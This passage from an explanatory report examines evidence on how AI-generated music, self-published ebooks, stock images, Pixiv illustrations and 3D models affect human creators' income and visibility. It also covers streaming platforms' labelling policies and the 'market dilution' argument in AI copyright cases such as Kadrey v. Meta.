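Listeners also seem to underestimate how much AI music they have. In the 2026 survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, and found at least one such track in nearly 57 per cent of them. The two groups were different people, and one AI track among a thousand songs was enough to count.

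### What the services have done

The main streaming services disagree about what to look for. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* compares most of their policies, and *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) describes Apple's latest rules.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
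| Deezer | Its own detector | Tags it, doesn't recommend it, and removes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Artists' disclosures and its own review of artist profiles | Puts a badge on invented artists and doesn't recommend them by default |
| Apple Music | Compulsory disclosure by labels and distributors | Plans to show a "Made With AI" label from late 2026 |
| TIDAL | Its own checks for fully AI tracks | Tags them and pays them no royalties |
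| Qobuz | Its own detector | Tags tracks, and removes those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams |

None of these policies bans AI songs outright. Deezer's policy limits how often people come across AI songs, but genuine plays of them still earn royalties. TIDAL's policy protects the royalty pool, but AI songs can still take up time that someone would have spent listening to a human singer. At the current level of genuine listening to AI songs on Deezer, a rule like TIDAL's would be worth only $49 to the singer in the example, but it would be worth far more if AI songs became popular.

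Spotify's badge depends on who the artist appears to be, not on how the music was made. Spotify says that AI use covers a broad spectrum, whereas it can determine more clearly whether a profile represents a real person. As a result, Xania Monet, whose lyrics a poet wrote, could lose her place in recommendations, while "Rubberz" could keep its place because Fenix Flexin is a real person. Spotify also offers voluntary credits that let artists say how they used AI in a song.

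Apple depends on honest disclosure, which could be a serious weakness. SubmitHub's comparison of creators' statements with its detector's results suggested that nearly a third might have wrongly denied using AI. Some of those denials may be true, since detectors make mistakes and people disagree about what counts as using AI. But musicians who expect to lose listeners by admitting AI use have a reason not to disclose it.

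Streaming services can remove spam without determining how each song was made. Music Business Worldwide reports that Spotify removed over 75 million tracks as spam in the year to September 2025. Deezer will also remove AI tracks that go six months without a play. Removing unplayed tracks reduces clutter in the catalogue but can't raise anyone's royalties, because those tracks weren't earning any.

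Record companies want restrictions on charts too. In July 2026 a coalition including the three major labels proposed that official charts admit AI-made recordings only if they are lawful, "substantially human-made" and free of suspected stream manipulation. IFPI, the recording industry's international body, has begun applying these principles to charts it runs, including several in Latin America. Charts that follow these rules will be a weaker measure of how popular AI songs are, since a song made entirely by a generator could have millions of willing listeners and still not appear.

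### Do people avoid AI songs, or just not find them?

Deezer attributes the low listening figures for machine-generated tracks to its own filtering. It leaves the tracks it detects out of editorial playlists and automatic recommendations, so listeners have to search for them or follow a link. The company has an interest in saying its measures work, but the explanation is plausible, since a new song by an unknown act has few other ways to reach people.

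The libraries of new subscribers also suggest that filtering matters. More than half of these subscribers, who came from services with different rules, had at least one AI track saved. Many probably didn't know it was AI-generated, which is plausible if people can't hear the difference.

Apple's listening figure suggests that filtering isn't the whole explanation. It is about as low as Deezer's, although the policy Apple had announced by then relied on optional tags from labels and distributors. The low figure would be strong evidence of weak demand if Apple recommended AI songs as freely as others. But Apple may have kept them out of recommendations, since Schusser said it had built its own technology to recognise AI tracks.

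Spotify began excluding invented artists only in September 2026. No AI act had reached the top 7,000 when Music Ally reported, although some may have had too little time to build an audience, and Spotify says it also tries to keep "slop" out of its recommendations.

Deezer's 0.15 to 0.45 per cent measures how much people listen to AI songs when the service doesn't recommend them. A service could separate the two explanations by recommending unlabelled AI songs and songs by equally unknown musicians to randomly chosen listeners, then comparing how often they skip or save each kind. If listeners liked the AI songs as much as the others, human musicians' royalties on Deezer would depend heavily on the service continuing to filter AI songs out of its recommendations.

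## Self-published books on Amazon

Deezer tags the AI songs it detects and leaves them out of its recommendations. Amazon ranks AI-written books alongside other books and doesn't label them for customers. Its ebook shop therefore gives better evidence than Deezer of what AI work earns when customers aren't told about it. The shop also makes about two-thirds of the world's ebook sales. Through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing service, anyone can list a book at almost no cost and without an editor's approval.

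Two studies of AI's effect on this market seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel find that AI added a large number of books that few people read, that readers benefited slightly, and that human authors continued much as before. But Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, find that books without any AI text now earn less per title.

### Three times as many books

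Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks using Amazon's search results. About 100,000 came out each month from 2020 to the middle of 2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In the busiest month of 2025, Amazon had 9.1 times as many new travel books as in the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but only 1.3 times as many in general literature and fiction. Counts based on ISBNs (official book numbers) missed the early part of the increase because many people who publish only on Amazon never apply for one.

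The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of more than 50,000 titles through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. They found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books containing it rose to 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025. This fits the release figures, because if monthly releases triple and the whole increase comes from AI, two-thirds of new books should contain AI text. As on Deezer, AI works seem mostly to have added to what people were already making.

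Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they used the number of customer ratings to measure how much people read each book. They adjusted for age by estimating how many ratings each book would have six years after release. AI books get 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also have worse sales ranks and lower star ratings.

Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In a separate sample from eight narrower subjects, AI books released in 2023 had 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books, but only 35 per cent fewer than other books by the same author. People whose first book came out after 2022 used AI in over 40 per cent of their books, compared with about 10 per cent for established authors. Among established authors, the less successful used it more. By 2025, the gap between an author's AI books and their other books had narrowed,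 probably because the software had improved, since authors' practice with AI did not clearly explain the change.

### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

In January 2026, before running any AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. They compared the 3.6 million ebooks of 2020–2022 with the 6.7 million of 2023–2025 and simulated a market made up entirely of books from one period or the other.

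| Number of books in the AI period | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Same as before | −13% |
| Actual number | +21% |
| Twice as many | +24% |
| Three times as many | +53% |

With equal numbers of books, readers are worse off, because the average book from 2023–2025 attracts fewer readers. The "quarter to a half" figure comes from the last two rows, where the markets are larger. The simulation filled these markets by drawing at random from all books released in 2023–2025, including the human-written bestsellers. The largest market had about 10.8 million books, 1.6 times as many as actually came out in those three years, and therefore about 1.6 times as many human bestsellers. AI detection later showed that the number of human-written books had hardly changed and that the growth in releases came mostly from little-read AI books.

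The May version estimates only how much readers would lose if the AI books of a given year disappeared and everything else stayed the same. By this measure, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.44 per cent in 2023, 3.26 per cent in 2024 and 7.23 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent under other plausible assumptions about how closely readers think one new book can replace another. In the abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage and write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". They also replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title, which suits a study based on how many people rate a book.

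Even 7 per cent may overstate what readers gained overall. The estimate covers only new releases, so the gain is smaller as a share of all reading, which includes older books. It also leaves out the time people spend searching through poor books, and it assumes that human authors would have written the same books without AI. However, the estimate grew more than sixteenfold in two years, and AI books were still improving at the end of the period.

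The gain comes from the middle of the market. Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the paper, compares cheap books to extra "shots on goal", but few became bestsellers. In the May version, faster growth in releases did not improve the 200 most-read books of each month and category, but it did improve the books ranked below them. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the typical book ranked 1,000th in its month and category sells only 57 copies in five years.

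### What authors earned

Chakrabarty and colleagues examined sales directly, using daily Amazon records from one of the five biggest American publishers. They matched these records to 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books with practically no sales and sampled at random from the rest within genres and release periods. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector that divides a text into passages and classifies each one separately. They counted a book as having "substantial" AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

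The table covers each book's launch, which includes advance orders and the first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Some books in the middle row may be entirely human-written. Pangram's reported error rate on human text is 0.04 per cent, so a human-written novel of 200 passages has about an 8 per cent chance of having at least one passage wrongly flagged as machine-generated. Such errors are very unlikely to put a human-written novel in the bottom row.

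Going by the table, the average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. That is fairly close to the 61 per cent gap in ratings, although the two studies used different measures. Books with substantial AI text were also rarer among the most successful, making up 10 per cent of the top twentieth by launch sales.

But their share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while genuine listening to AI songs on Deezer was less than half a per cent of all streams. The figure for novels covers only books released since 2023 and would be lower if it included older titles, but the difference from music is still very large. Customers paid $643,000 for 80,431 copies of one novel with substantial AI text in its first year, and $1.7 million for the eight titles published under one author's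 name, before Amazon took its share.

Other people make money by publishing many books. The romance novelist known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 books under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 per book. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), Hart says Kindle's algorithm favours authors who release at least one book a month. Amazon limits each author to three new titles a day, or more than a thousand a year, which is well above Hart's output.

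### A sample that starts empty

The study's most quoted result is that the number of books with sales grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54 per cent. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this as a fall in revenue "per book sold", but revenue per copy rose by about a fifth, because the number of copies sold grew only 7.3-fold.

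Much of the 19-fold growth comes from how the researchers built the sample. It includes only books released in 2023 or later, so in the first quarter it contains only that quarter's new books, and each later quarter adds more. Suppose authors released 100 books every quarter, and each book earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books would earn $100,000, or $1,000 each. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books would earn $220,000, or $169 each. Revenue per selling book would fall by 83 per cent without any author earning less than before.

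Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of launches avoids this problem. For each book that sold at least one copy, they added up revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days, then compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025. Launch revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven among books with no AI text. Poorly selling AI books can't have lowered the average for books with no AI text, because it doesn't include them.

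This is the best evidence so far that human authors' income per book has fallen since AI books arrived, but it is much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. Launch revenue rose in 2024 for books with no AI text, with a little and with a lot, although AI books were already spreading quickly. If AI books were reducing other authors' revenue that year, something else was raising it by more. That other factor may have faded in 2025, which would have lowered revenue even if AI had no effect. Three years of data are too few to separate its effect from AI's.

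Fantasy and horror, which the researchers group together, are the exception among the genres. AI text appeared there last and was least common, and launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general decline in the market would have affected this genre too. That makes a general decline less likely, but readers may have moved from other genres to fantasy, which would produce the same pattern without AI.

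Science fiction provides weak evidence in the other direction. The genre's average launch revenue rose by 4 per cent for all books but fell for books with no AI text, as would happen if AI books were taking their sales. But science fiction makes up only 3.1 per cent of the sample, or about 140 books a year, so a single book earning $140,000 would raise a year's average by $1,000.

Human authors may also have faced more competition from each other. The researchers report that the number of books released since the start of 2023 grew 38.3-fold by early 2026, so the sample has about 376 books from the first quarter of 2023. Over the whole period, it averages nearly 700 books a quarter with no AI text. If the sample follows the market, the number of human-written books in these genres almost doubled. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures also suggest an increase in romance, which makes up about 60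 per cent of the sample. New romance titles roughly tripled, yet the category had one of the lowest shares of AI books. More human competitors could lower each author's revenue, and if many of them were beginners, average revenue would fall even if established authors earned as much as before.

A different bias could hide some of the harm. Less successful authors are more likely to start using AI, and when they do, the remaining human-written books should look better on average. Following the same authors over several years would help with both problems.

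The study's other evidence of crowding comes from the top 25 sampled books in each genre. Books without substantial AI text held about 88 per cent of these places where few of the available books had such text, and about 63 per cent where many did. This shows that some AI books can compete for high ranks. But the number of places is fixed, so each one an AI book takes is lost to another book, even if total spending on books has grown enough to make up for the loss.

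### How far the two studies disagree

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Ebooks in all 30 Amazon categories, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre fiction with some sales, 2023–2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word previews | Whole books |
| Measure of success | Ratings, projected to six years | Sales and revenue, mostly around launch |
| Result for AI books | 61% fewer ratings | About half the revenue |
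| Result for other books | Number and average usage steady | Launch revenue down in seven of eight genres |

The studies agree that the average AI book does much worse than the average human one and that AI books have become more successful over time. Their estimates of how common AI books are differ widely, at over 60 per cent of new releases in 2025 and 20 per cent of the whole fiction sample, but they are compatible. Reimers and Waldfogel, who give the higher figure, include travel guides and computer manuals, where AI is most common, as well as books that nobody buys. They also count a book as AI if the detector finds any AI text in the preview.

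Reimers and Waldfogel find that human-written books attracted about as many ratings in 2025 as before AI, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues find that they earned less. One possible reason for the difference is that the first result covers every kind of book and the second only self-published genre fiction.

The two teams also calculate averages differently. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of their numbers, which gives far less weight to bestsellers than an ordinary average does. Suppose nine authors earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $100,000. If the tenth author's income halves, the ordinary average falls by 46 per cent, but the average calculated by Reimers and Waldfogel's method falls by only 7 per cent. So the typical human-written book could be doing about as well as before while the most successful ones earn much less.

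The ratings figures are also uncertain for recent books. For a book released in late 2025, the six-year figure is mostly a projection from how quickly books gained ratings over two months in 2026. Ratings don't measure income either, since an author who cuts the price of a novel may keep all of its readers but earn less.

Reimers and Waldfogel find that AI has not displaced established authors, based on how much those authors publish. Established authors have released more books since 2024, but according to the latest version of the paper, their output without AI has stayed steady, so the increase came from books with AI text. An author who publishes as many books as before may still earn less from each one, and might keep writing for some time before giving up.

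Neither study measures whether total spending on ebooks has grown, which could offset the share that AI books take. The publisher's records could help settle this because they cover about 500,000 titles and at least 95 per cent of daily ebook sales, but Chakrabarty and colleagues used only a sample of the new books. An analysis that included older titles could show how much of the money spent on AI books was diverted from other authors.

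### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, gives readers access to millions of titles for $12 a month. About half of the ebooks Reimers and Waldfogel sampled were in it. Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages subscribers read, so authors can lose money the same way as musicians who share a pro-rata pool.

As a made-up example, suppose the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages, so each page earns half a cent. If 1,000 subscribers finish an author's 300-page novel, she receives $1,500. If subscribers then read an extra billion pages of AI books and the fund stays the same, each page earns about 0.45 cents and she receives $1,364, which is 9 per cent less for the same number of readers. However, Amazon decides the size of the fund each month and could prevent the loss by adding $5 million.

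The subscription also lets readers who would hesitate to spend $4.99 on an unknown author's novel borrow it at no extra cost. This helps human beginners as well as people who publish AI books by the dozen. Payment by the page gives some protection against the worst books, since a book that a reader abandons after 20 pages earns only ten cents in the example.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with no AI text led those with substantial AI text in share of sales, but that this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles. This is consistent with the subscription helping AI books compete. But the comparison is between two groups of only a handful of genres, which also differ in other ways, such as how quickly their readers get through books. The sales records also don't separate borrowing from buying, and the researchers calculated revenue from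 the price of a copy, so they could not measure whether AI books reduced what authors receive per page.

### Would labels help human authors?

Amazon already collects some of the information needed to label books that contain AI text. Its rules require authors to report text that an AI tool created, even if they edited it heavily, but not text they wrote themselves with AI assistance. None of the 14,419 books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample had a disclosure for readers about whether it contained AI text. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants labels to be compulsory.

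Hidden AI text adds to dilution only if people buy AI books they would have turned down if the books had been labeled. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that secrecy gives AI books an advantage, but they have no data to test it. Amazon could test this by showing labels to only some customers and comparing what the two groups buy.

Labels would also have to be reliable. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after allegations that AI had written much of it, which Ballard denied. If a publisher with editors can be unsure whether AI wrote a book it has accepted, a shop that receives 300,000 new books a month can't rely on authors to label their work honestly. It would need to run detectors and let authors appeal, because a false label could ruin a human author's sales.

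Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may not appear among the related titles on Amazon, because so many AI books match the same search terms. This is a plausible explanation of how AI books take sales, but his study could not test it because it could not observe Amazon's recommendations. Better labels would make little-known authors' books easier to find only if readers could use the labels to filter their search results, or if Amazon ranked labelled books lower.

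### Market dilution in copyright law

Whether AI books take money from human authors also matters in American courts. Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models, and the companies reply that this is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including how the copying affects the market for the original work. Traditionally, the worry was that people would buy the copy instead of the original. "Market dilution" is the theory that a company also harms this market if it copies books to train a model that floods the market with competing books, even if those books reproduce nothing from the originals.

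In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria asked repeatedly at the hearing whether AI could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). He ruled for Meta that June. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he rejected two claims of harm because Llama did not reproduce a meaningful amount of the authors' text and the authors had no right to a monopoly on licensing books for AI training. He took the third, dilution of the market by AI-generated works, more seriously and thought its importance would vary with the type of work, but the authors had offered no real evidence of it. Winters and Mechling (2025), in *From Input to Impact*, point out that "any meaningful evidence"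 would have been enough for that part of the case to continue.

Two days earlier, another judge in the same district, William Alsup, had rejected the theory in a case against Anthropic. *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, a comparison of the rulings by the law firm Fenwick, explains that he did not count competition from books that copy nothing as a harm under copyright law. The Copyright Office has endorsed the theory, but an article in Lawfare warns judges against presuming such harm, because new media have often enlarged the market for older works and made them more valuable.

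Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as the kind of evidence missing in Kadrey. It would help authors, but a defendant could point to several gaps. The study can't prove that AI caused the fall in revenue, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of human-written books held steady. Pangram can detect AI text, but the study doesn't link the AI books to Llama or any other model. The sample also consists of self-published books, while Richard Kadrey, after whom the case is named, writes fantasy for a large publisher. Fantasy and horror was the one genre where books with no AI text earned more.

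A court would also need to connect the harm to the copying. Competition alone doesn't infringe copyright, so it matters whether models could have produced these novels without training on the authors' books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for traces of that training in phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0 per cent of the text in the 50 highest-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 per cent in the 50 highest-earning books with none. But in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the figure was only 19.1 per cent. The gap between human bestsellers and prize novels is therefore more than twice as large as the gap between AI and human bestsellers. The measure may partly reflect how closely a book follows the conventions of its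 genre, and it can't show that a model copied from any particular book.

In June 2026, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal early, but they did not ask the Ninth Circuit to review the ruling on dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that on 8 July the judge made them wait so the appeal could proceed with other cases in a "tidy package".

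In the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, the authors and publishers are now relying on market dilution. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 55 outside groups and individuals who have filed opinions in the case, besides her own organisation, Authors Alliance. The Alliance represents authors but opposes the dilution theory, arguing that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Human novelists also learn from books and then compete with them, and a rule against dilution could one day apply to people who use earlier works in research or criticism. Supporters can answer that no human novelist publishes 200 books a year, but a judge who accepts that answer will have to decide how many competing books are too many.

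## Stock images and illustration

Stock images are ready-made pictures that people license for articles, advertisements and websites. Most buyers, such as a company that needs a photograph of a handshake, want a picture that suits their purpose and care little who made it. A preference for human work therefore gives stock photographers very little protection, and less than it gives novelists.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

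*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock image marketplaces. In December 2022, the company announced that it would let contributors sell AI-generated images, starting six months later. Contributors must label these images, buyers can filter them out, and the company suspends anyone it catches mislabeling them. For legal reasons, it still bans AI-generated images of real brands. This let Goldberg and Lam compare 1,445 search terms that were mostly open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. If sales of tennis ball pictures change after the new rule and sales of Starbucks pictures don't, AI is the most likely cause.

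Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates of how the open markets changed compared with the brand markets.

| | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

These estimates imply that AI images made up about 64 per cent of new images in the open markets and about 60 per cent of sales. Both shares are rough, since the 2025 version of the study put AI's share of new images at only 36 per cent. Still, the two shares are much closer than AI music's shares of uploads and listening on Deezer.

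The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so AI sellers could not undercut anyone. Buyers chose labelled AI images over human-made ones. These buyers had little reason to care whether an image was AI-made, but people who pick art for its own sake may respond to labels differently.

Human output fell too, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced established authors on Amazon. However, the 29 per cent fall in active artists may overstate how many people left. Artists count as active only in months when they upload human-made images, so a photographer who switched entirely to AI would drop out of the count while still earning money on the site.

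### Did buyers gain while contributors lost?

Some buyers almost certainly gained. They used many more pictures at unchanged prices, presumably because they found more that suited them. But they pay a monthly fee for a set number of images, so a buyer with downloads left pays nothing extra for a picture they only half want. The sales data also show only whether an image has ever sold, not how often. Sales rose 82 per cent, but buyers may have benefited by much less.

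Goldberg and Lam also report that quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent for human-made images in the newer estimates. They measured quality with software that predicts whether an image would have sold before AI arrived. A high score may partly mean that an image resembles old bestsellers, and image generators are good at producing such images.

The evidence on variety is mixed. The 2025 version found that new images became more varied overall, although human-made ones became slightly less varied. According to the newer results, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which limits how much variety they add, and human artists have responded by moving into niches.

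Human contributors lost sales as a group. Artists receive a third of the net price for each image licensed, so 28 per cent fewer sales means roughly 28 per cent less income from human-made work. Since 29 per cent fewer artists were sharing that income, the average for those still active hardly changed. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which the remaining makers recovered their old share once others had quit. But the artists who left seem to have been the weaker sellers, so the average should have risen if everyone who stayed had sold as much as before. Since it hardly changed, many of those who stayed probably sold less.

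The 2025 version also compares markets whose images mostly show people with other markets. Anyone selling an image of a recognisable person needs that person's permission, which may be awkward to arrange for a face that a generator produced. Human-made output fell by 17 per cent in the markets that mostly show people and by 23 per cent in the others. Goldberg and Lam take this difference as a sign that labels and legal requirements can help human and AI work coexist. But sales of human-made images fell by nearly a third in both groups.

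They also warn that small, niche markets are particularly at risk. The results only partly support this. The share of new human-made images that sold fell more in smaller markets (7 percentage points) than in larger ones (4 points), but total sales of human-made images fell less in smaller markets (23 per cent) than in larger ones (38 per cent).

This is stronger evidence in the copyright dispute over market dilution than either book study, because the brand markets show what would probably have happened without AI images. But it doesn't show which companies' models made those images, or whose pictures the companies had copied to train them.

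### Pixiv's illustrators

Illustrators who draw for fans should be less vulnerable to AI competition than stock photographers, because their audiences often know them by name. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. The NovelAI image generator came out on 3 October 2022. It was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics. The generator was less useful for comics because it kept changing characters' faces and clothes between panels.

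Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists. Over the next six months, established illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer works than if they had kept pace with the comic artists. The fall was 14.3 per cent among those who regularly linked to paid subscriptions or shops, and about 15 per cent among the most productive 1 per cent. Illustrators in the less productive half uploaded about 7 per cent more. AI may have helped some of them with sketches or details, though the researchers call this explanation speculative.

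Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists used AI for most of their later posts. Newcomers supplied most of the AI images, and new illustrators each uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Pixiv's viewers can look at illustrations for free, so many artists depend on attention to find paying subscribers. Kim and colleagues measured attention by counting bookmarks, which viewers use to save works. After the launch, illustrations gained about 30 per cent fewer bookmarks per month than if they had kept pace with comics. The true loss may be smaller, because viewers who moved from illustrations to comics would reduce bookmarks for illustrations and increase those for comics.

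The losses were larger where AI images were more common. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art, and AI users posted far more pictures of characters from the video game *Genshin Impact*, relative to what people had posted before, than from *Demon Slayer*, a comic and animated series. If AI users posted half as many pictures of one series each month as human illustrators used to, and none of another, the trend across series implies that illustrations of the first would gain about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks each than illustrations of the second. Illustrators who specialise in the first would upload only about 7 per cent less, and that relationship could be due to chance.

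Illustrators in the most affected areas tried to avoid the competition. They made less use of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from slightly more series. As in the stock image market, they moved to where there were fewer machine-made pictures, which protects them only until AI users follow.

The data end in March 2023, just before Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images, so they can't show whether those measures helped. They also can't show how artists coped with the much better generators of later years.

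Many illustrators also take commissions, and this work may have fared better. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examines a Chinese art commission platform where orders and total revenue rose after an image generator leaked online. The growth came mainly from individuals ordering pictures for themselves, and it mostly benefited artists who were already on the platform. A cheap image generator can help illustrators fill more orders, but that advantage may shrink if customers learn to use the tool themselves.

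### Outcompeted, or unwilling to take part?

An artist may upload less because viewers and buyers have gone elsewhere, or because she doesn't want AI companies to use her work. A policy requiring those companies to ask permission and pay for training data might bring back artists who withdrew in protest, but it wouldn't by itself restore lost customers.

The clearest evidence of photographers withdrawing their work predates the image generators of 2022. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied Unsplash, a website where photographers give their pictures away. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 images for training AI. Photographers whose pictures were included then cut their uploads by nearly 40 per cent, although hardly any of them could yet have lost work to AI-generated photographs.

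Few photographers closed their Unsplash accounts, and their posting on Instagram did not fall by a similar amount. They seem to have kept taking photographs but given fewer of them to Unsplash. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. Kim and colleagues point out that the study covers photographers whose work Unsplash's editors had selected, so a typical contributor might have reacted less. Photographers also lose no sales by leaving a free site, which makes it easier to protest that way.

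Goldberg and Lam found that uploads of human-made images to the stock image site fell by about 14 per cent in the six months between the announcement and the rule taking effect, compared with about 20 per cent afterwards. Much of the fall therefore came too early for AI images sold on that site to have caused it. Some contributors may have been protesting, while others may have expected to lose sales or started preparing AI images.

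On Unsplash, the professionals withdrew most. In the stock image market, however, average quality scores rose as soon as uploads fell, which suggests that the people who stopped were mostly those whose pictures were unlikely to sell. They seem more likely to have stopped because they expected to lose out than in protest, though weak sellers also give up less by protesting.

Bookmarks on Pixiv are better evidence of competition than uploads, because the comparison follows the same posts from month to month. A boycott by artists could explain part of the fall in uploads, but it wouldn't explain why viewers bookmarked fewer of the illustrations already posted.

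### 3D models that few people bought

CGTrader is a marketplace for 3D models used in games, films, architectural images and 3D printing. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that it began accepting AI-generated models about a year earlier. The press coverage, including Tangermann's article, relies on the company's own data for June 2025 to May 2026. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) puts AI's share at 17.6 per cent of uploads, 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue.

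These figures are not good evidence that buyers avoid AI models, because the first is a share of new uploads, while the other two appear to cover sales from the whole catalogue of more than two million models. CGTrader also reports that supply grew by 18.5 per cent. If "supply" means the total number of models on the site, that year's AI uploads made up only about 2.7 per cent of the catalogue at the end of the year. Buyers would then have chosen AI models roughly in proportion to their share of the catalogue. A fair test would compare AI and human-made models uploaded in the same month, because new models may sell better or worse than old ones.

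Other evidence does suggest that quality is a problem. Judging by their shares of purchases and revenue, AI-generated models sell for less than half the average price. In a survey of CGTrader's buyers, 20 per cent had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, 7 per cent used them only with heavy editing, and 5 per cent thought they worked well.

A stock picture only has to look right, but a 3D model also has to work in other software. A customer printing a figurine, for example, needs a model with correct dimensions and no holes in its surface, or the print will fail. An animator may need a character's surface divided so that its knees can bend. Some faults show up only when the buyer uses the file, like wrong train times in a machine-written travel guide. Only about 4 per cent of people who buy models for printing said that AI-generated ones worked well.

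CGTrader's rankings may also hold AI-generated models back. Its chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told *404 Media* that the site favours models with good sales and ratings over volume, which puts any new seller at a disadvantage. She acknowledged that growing AI uploads could make human artists harder to find. The company has reasons to praise both human and AI work, since it earns money from human-made models and is developing an AI design tool with the Chinese company Tencent.

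The technical barrier may not last. AI's share of purchases rose from about 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent during the year, and its share of uploads reached 24.1 per cent in the latest month. Lašaitė told Rogelberg that buyers prefer human-made models "at least at this point".

Human sellers may be losing income even though AI models bring in so little. CGPress's *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes forum posts by artists who say their sales on CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid have dropped significantly. People who are doing well have less reason to post, but CGTrader's figures are consistent with the complaint. The number of models sold grew by 5.1 per cent while average prices fell by 9.7 per cent. If that is the average price buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5 per cent, and revenue per model on the site by about 20 per cent. People made more than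 four-fifths of the new uploads, so AI models can directly explain only a small part of this, and most of the dilution seems to come from human sellers competing with one another.

The artists mainly blame AI-generated pictures and videos for lost sales. A furniture company that once bought a 3D model of a sofa for an advertisement can now generate the advertisement without one. That lost sale would not appear in CGTrader's figures for AI models. CGTrader sold 6 per cent fewer furniture models than the year before but 15 per cent more vehicle models, which fits this explanation if buyers use furniture mostly to fill rooms in pictures. But one year's change is weak evidence, and CGTrader says sellers are also flooding the furniture category.

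## Short online video

A buyer on CGTrader can look at a 3D model before paying for it. On TikTok, YouTube Shorts or Instagram, a program chooses the next clip, and the viewer spends a few seconds watching a bad one before she knows it's bad.

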